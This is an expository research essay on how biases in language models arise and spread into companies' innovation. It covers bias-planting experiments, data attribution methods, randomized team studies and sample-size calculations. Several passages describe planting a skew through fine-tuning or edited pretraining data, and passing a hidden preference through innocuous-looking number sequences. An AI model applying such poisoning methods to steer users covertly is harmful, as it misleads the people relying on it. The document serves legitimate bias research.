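For *Generative artificial intelligence in innovation management*, Mariani and Dwivedi (2024) surveyed leading innovation management scholars and drew up ten themes for future research. The ninth is "Misuse and unethical use of GenAI leading to biased innovation". *AI and Agile Software Development* (2025), a similar list from a workshop on software teams, describes AI's dependence on patterns in its training data as a limit on exploratory thinking. It calls for studies that track creativity and innovation over time in teams that use AI.

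In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) share Lu and colleagues' concern that AI may lead companies to miss the needs of less visible groups. They add that this could happen if companies use models to decide which customers to study, because models reproduce some groups' preferences less well than others'. They suggest combining AI with surveys of real people, but say that how to do this across a company's projects is an open empirical question.

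Academic research is partly divided between the two ends of this chain, so studies of training data seldom appear alongside studies of business ideas. Lu and colleagues, for example, left purely technical papers on model training out of their review of AI and entrepreneurship, which is reasonable for a review about founders.

### Planting a bias in the training data

A bias in a model's output does not reveal its source. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recommend AI prominently and overestimate salaries for AI jobs relative to similar jobs outside AI. This bias could easily affect what a team builds. It might come from training text that links AI with growth, hidden instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, or the preferences used in post-training. The paper leaves the origin of the skewed salary estimates to future work.

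The most direct way to test one cause is to create it. For the app example, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Write several thousand design briefs, each with one good digital answer and one good physical answer of similar length and quality.
2. Build three training sets from the same briefs. In one, 90% of the answers are digital, in another 10%, and in the third 50%.
3. Fine-tune copies of one base model on each set with identical settings.
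4. Give all the models new briefs and count the digital answers.

If the models differ by more than chance, the planted skew caused the difference, because nothing else in their training differed systematically. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 training lines that differed in several ways at once, so their comparison could not isolate a single cause.

Tracing a bias to its training data requires training several models on each dataset, because training is partly random. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured how much cognitive biases, such as an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, varied by chance when the same model was fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers then fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on each of two datasets. A bias comes mainly from pretraining if it stays with the pretrained model regardless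 of the fine-tuning data, and mainly from fine-tuning if it follows that data.

The choice of training stage matters because different biases may enter at different times. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that social biases emerge early in pretraining and then level off. But *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3, part of the measured bias stayed near its pretrained level while another part kept growing. The total rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning on examples to 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning. A skew planted only in fine-tuning would therefore poorly imitate a bias that commercial models acquire in pretraining.

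Planting a skew in pretraining costs much more, but researchers can repeat a short stretch of training instead of retraining the whole model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used this method on OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3 whose developers also published its training data and intermediate versions. The model tended to link certain professions with men or women. The researchers found training documents that mentioned those professions, swapped the gender of the pronouns, and repeated a stretch of training with the edited documents, starting from the version saved just before it. The bias fell in models of two sizes.

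Repeating the same training exactly gave slightly different models, so Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version at least three times. They retrained for only a few hundred steps early in pretraining, so a change that is clear at that point could fade over the trillions of words of training that follow, or grow in post-training.

Training examples can pass on a bias that isn't visible in their text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes models that picked up another model's preference for elephants by training on number sequences it had written. If a researcher asked a model that favors apps to write the "neutral" examples, they could carry that bias without any visible sign. The same neutral model should therefore write all the answers, both digital and physical, and the researchers should check that it is neutral.

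If a model develops a bias after being trained on deliberately skewed data, this shows that such data can cause that bias. It doesn't show that an existing model acquired the same bias that way, because other causes could produce it.

### Tracing a model's output back to its data

Data attribution approaches the problem from the other end. Researchers start with something a finished model wrote and look for the training examples responsible for it. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the model's behaviour would change if its developers removed one example and trained again. For a training example z and an output q,

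influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g is a gradient, the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would most affect how well it predicts the text. The influence is large when learning z would push the parameters in a direction that also makes q more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training penalty curves around the finished model, which affects how far the parameters would move. H is too large to calculate and invert for a language model, so every practical method uses an approximation.

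To trace a bias, it would be better to subtract a training example's influence on one answer from its influence on another. If q₁ is a digital answer to a brief and q₂ a physical one, the difference shows whether the training example z pushed the model towards digital answers or only helped it write about the subject.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this kind of subtraction on small models where they knew the right answer. They trained one model on all the data and another without any sentence that showed a certain grammatical pattern or concerned a certain fact. They kept the cases that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

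The methods' accuracy depended on what they were tracing. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples showed the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while a keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

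Some of those indirect examples may have helped. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one of them, the share of well-documented facts that the Wikipedia model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, Nadkarni and colleagues found that removing documents that mentioned both names made OLMo 2 worse at facts it had just learned, but it still did far better than guessing the most common answer.

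A preference for apps is probably even harder to trace than a fact. It could come from millions of product reviews, news stories and job advertisements, each with a tiny effect. Influence functions can miss effects that examples have only as a group. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data. Researchers who find a high influence score therefore still need to confirm it with the retraining experiment.

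Other tools look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches an OLMo model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with the model's answer and shows them within about 4.5 seconds. A match proves that the phrase was in the data, but the model might have produced it without that document, and the match does not explain why the model produced this idea rather than another.

Many ideas will also have no match, because the model expresses them in new words. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace loses the source of longer pieces of code once someone renames the variables. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same tool on moral judgements by OLMo 2. Of the words that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in the decision. A search for the origin of an app proposal could likewise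 find the source of its stock phrases but not the source of the choice to propose an app.

The methods work best together. Attribution can identify documents that may matter, retraining without them can test whether they do, and adding different amounts of deliberately skewed data can show how the strength of the effect changes.

### Why comparing users with non-users is not enough

A model's bias is hard to trace in the work of companies that already use AI, because other changes may affect that work at the same time. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis by Cheng and Gao of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. After ChatGPT's release, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%, and ideas converged most in categories where AI could more easily help with ideation. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but many founders may also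 have rushed to build products around the same new technology, which would make launches more alike even if none of them had asked a chatbot for ideas.

Comparing users with non-users after ChatGPT's release would have the same self-selection problem as the studies of artists and scientists, since a team that likes software may be more likely both to adopt an AI tool and to build an app. It would also mix the effect of the model's bias with the effect of having any assistant, because an assistant that speeds up programming could lead to more apps even if it never recommended building one.

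A resemblance between people and models does not show which influenced the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three models with those of people on the prediction website Metaculus. Across five subject areas, the pattern of people's errors before ChatGPT already matched the models' pattern closely (r = 0.87), though even a correlation this high is uncertain with only five areas. The models could not have caused those earlier human errors, and may have learned the pattern from human writing. A researcher who had looked only at later forecasts and found the same match could easily have mistaken it for AI influence.

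### An experiment with teams

Researchers could avoid these problems by randomly assigning each team to use a model that leans towards digital products, one that leans towards physical products, a neutral model, or no AI. All three models should come from the same base model, and independent judges should first confirm that the models' ideas are equally good. Otherwise, teams might choose digital products because the digital model's ideas are better rather than because the model is biased.

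Testing models with opposite biases, as in the experiment on opinionated autocomplete, also shows whether bias is easier to pass on in one direction than the other. Hossain and colleagues found such an asymmetry. The biased model made students describe women as less independent but barely changed how they described men.

The neutral model is as important a comparison as the group without AI. In that experiment, students who worked without AI had a gap of 0.117 between men and women, between the gaps for the neutral and biased models. The biased model widened the gap by 0.125 compared with unaided students and by 0.210 compared with students who used the neutral model. The neutral model may have reduced the students' own stereotypes, so a comparison with unaided work alone would have hidden part of the biased model's effect.

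Teams that share an office may also share ideas. If they do, researchers should assign each model to whole departments or companies rather than individual teams, because one model's suggestions could spread to teams using another and make the two models' effects look more alike than they are.

The software should record every suggestion, including those the team ignores, along with the time and the request that led to it. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) did something similar on a small scale, analysing which predicted words people accepted or rejected as they wrote stories, and how the stories changed. For teams, each idea could be numbered when it first appears, so that people who don't know which model the team used can link it to later drafts. Matching text, as Huang and colleagues did, is quicker but loses track of an idea once someone rewrites it or turns it into a drawing.

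The same people could then visit each project every month or two and record its current concept, any prototype, and finally the product, patent application or paper. They would need at least four kinds of measurement:

- **Direction:** the share of ideas that are digital, using categories that the researchers publish in advance.
- **Diversity:** how much ideas from different teams differ when the teams work on the same brief.
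- **Quality:** ratings by customers or experts who don't know which model the team used.
- **Survival:** which ideas the team keeps at each stage, and which of them came from the model.

Direction is easier to test than diversity because each team's product can be classed as digital or not, whereas diversity is measured once per group, so an experiment with four groups gives only four scores. To test whether two groups' scores differ by more than chance, researchers can reshuffle the teams between those groups thousands of times and count how often a gap at least as large appears. Several earlier studies treated pairs of teams as independent, which this method avoids.

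Researchers also have to control where else AI enters the process. De Freitas and colleagues warn that a model trained on a company's past decisions can copy the biases of the people who made those decisions. If such a model screened the teams' ideas, it might remove or strengthen the planted bias, and the teams would appear to have made that change themselves.

### How many teams would it take?

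The following numbers are invented. Without a biased model, half of all teams build something digital. The biased model proposes digital ideas 60% of the time instead of 50%, which is a lean of 10 points. Its suggestions supply 30% of the final content, and people's own ideas supply the other 70% and do not change. The share of digital products is then

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

A 10-point lean in the model has become a 3-point shift in what teams build. To detect it, a common rule gives the number of teams needed in each group:

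n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical share of digital products and d is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions of allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Together they require a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The difference between two groups of size n has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

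With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, n is 4 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 independent teams in each group. Huang and colleagues had 148 teams in total. A smaller study could easily miss the effect and make it look as if teams had filtered out the bias.

Spiro's study found no significant influence of models on human forecasts, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's figures imply about 1,300. With the 179 questions available, it could reliably detect an effect of 0.063. The estimated effect, 0.023, is 2.7 times smaller, so detecting it reliably would take about 7.5 times as many questions.

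Strengthening the lean greatly reduces the number of teams needed, because that number depends on the square of the difference. The other invented assumptions are unchanged in the table.

| Models compared | Share of digital products | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point lean and neutral | 53% and 50% | about 4,400 |
| Opposite 10-point leans | 53% and 47% | about 1,100 |
| Opposite 20-point leans | 56% and 44% | about 280 |
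| Opposite 40-point leans | 62% and 38% | about 70 |

A 40-point lean means that one model proposes digital ideas 90% of the time and the other 10%. An experiment with a lean this strong is affordable, but teams might notice the lean and resist it, or follow it in a way they would never follow a weak one. Researchers should test at least two strengths. If doubling the lean doubles the shift in teams' ideas, they have some reason to use these results to estimate the effect of a weaker, more realistic lean.

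The assumption that 30% of the lean reaches the product matters just as much. If 65% reached it, as the career plans suggest for a short writing task, a 10-point lean would shift products by 6.5 points, and about 950 teams per group would be enough to detect the shift. After months of testing and revision, much less than 30% of the lean might remain.

Several ideas from each team also help, though ideas from one team tend to be alike. If each team contributes m ideas whose directions have a correlation of ρ, the number of teams is multiplied by

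(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m

With five ideas per team and a correlation of 0.2 between a team's ideas, the number of teams needed falls to 0.36 of the original, from 4,400 to 1,600. Each further idea reduces the number by less, and even unlimited ideas per team would require about 890 teams. Repeated tasks on different subjects may work better, because a team that likes apps for fitness may not like them for gardening. For opposite 20-point leans, five ideas or tasks per team reduce the number needed to about 100 teams per group.

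Each team could also use one model on one task and the other model on a second, and so serve as its own comparison. With the original 3-point difference and the same correlation of 0.2, this design would need about 3,600 teams, compared with about 8,900 in two separate groups. But teams might carry ideas or habits from the first model into the second task, and there is some evidence that a model's effects outlast its use.

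None of these ways of reducing the number of teams helps much with the last link, because a team usually launches at most one product. If a quarter of teams launched something, opposite 20-point leans would mean that 14% of all teams in one group and 11% in the other launched a digital product. Detecting that gap would take about 1,900 teams per group instead of 280. Counting only the teams that launched would reduce the number needed but undo the random assignment, since the model may influence which projects finish. A better approach would be to record what every team is working on after, say, six months, and include the last concept of any project that has stopped.

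### How the bias got there

If teams with the digital model build more digital products, random assignment shows that the model caused the difference, but not how. The model may have put apps into the first drafts, or later made apps look easier to build.

Mediation analysis is the usual statistical method for dividing an effect into such routes. It estimates how the model changes an intermediate step, such as the number of apps in the drafts, and how that step relates to the final product. Researchers assign the model at random, but teams choose which suggestions to put in their drafts. A team with a programmer may accept more app suggestions, but it would also have been more likely to build an app without them. Researchers could then mistake the programmer's effect for an effect of the suggestions.

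Researchers could measure each team's skills beforehand and adjust for them, but this would help only with differences they thought to measure. Some causes arise during the experiment. If the model saves a team time, the team may draft more apps and get further with building one, and ordinary adjustment cannot cleanly separate these two effects.

More reliably, researchers could randomise the later steps as well. Each time a team asks for help, the software could prepare one digital and one physical suggestion and show one of them at random. Comparing the resulting drafts would show the effect of seeing a digital idea. At the selection stage, researchers could give other teams a random mixture of drafts from all four groups, without saying where they came from. This would show whether digital ideas survive because selectors like them or because their authors defend them.

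These extra experiments would replace the weakest assumptions with direct comparisons. They still would not reveal every route from the training data to each team's innovations, because each team follows only one path.

### Secret data, changing models and confidential projects

The companies behind the most widely used models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot trace those models' biases back to the data. They can still bias a model with hidden instructions and study how that affects the work people do with it, as Hossain and colleagues did. To trace a bias all the way from training data to a team's innovations, they need an open model with published data, but such a model may be weaker than the tools teams normally use.

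A supplier may also update or withdraw a model halfway through a long project, leaving teams without the tool they were assigned. Researchers can prevent this by running a fixed copy on their own computers, but after several months it will seem dated, and team members may turn to a better chatbot without saying so, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Regular surveys of what people use would at least show how serious the problem is.

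Companies will be reluctant to release logs of unfinished products. Their own staff could classify the ideas and pass on only the categories, which would be enough to measure direction. Measuring diversity across companies is harder, because someone must compare the ideas of competitors. A trusted outside organisation could do this and publish only the averages. Patent applications would be a slow substitute, since they usually stay secret for 18 months.

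Procter & Gamble's workshop shows that a large company will let researchers randomly assign AI for real work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that the best proposals were good enough to enter the company's innovation pipeline. Following those proposals now would be an inexpensive way to study the last link, whether AI affected what the company developed. It would not show whether a particular bias in the AI had an effect, because everyone with AI used much the same assistant.

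Hossain and colleagues told their students about the gender bias only after the students had submitted their essays. Waiting to disclose a bias is also harder to justify when a company is deliberately given a biased tool for a project that may cost it millions or determine whether someone keeps a job than it is in a short exercise. The planted bias should therefore favor one of several options that are equally good as far as anyone can tell, such as digital over physical solutions to the same problem, and should never work against a group of customers or employees.

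Managers should know that the models have different leans before they agree to the experiment, even if nobody tells them which team has which model. An independent committee should be able to stop the experiment if one group's projects start to fail. Telling teams about the leans could change the result, but the leans may still influence their work. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted even after a warning that AI can make mistakes. Researchers could test this by telling half the teams which way their model leans, and companies could learn whether disclosure is enough to protect their projects.
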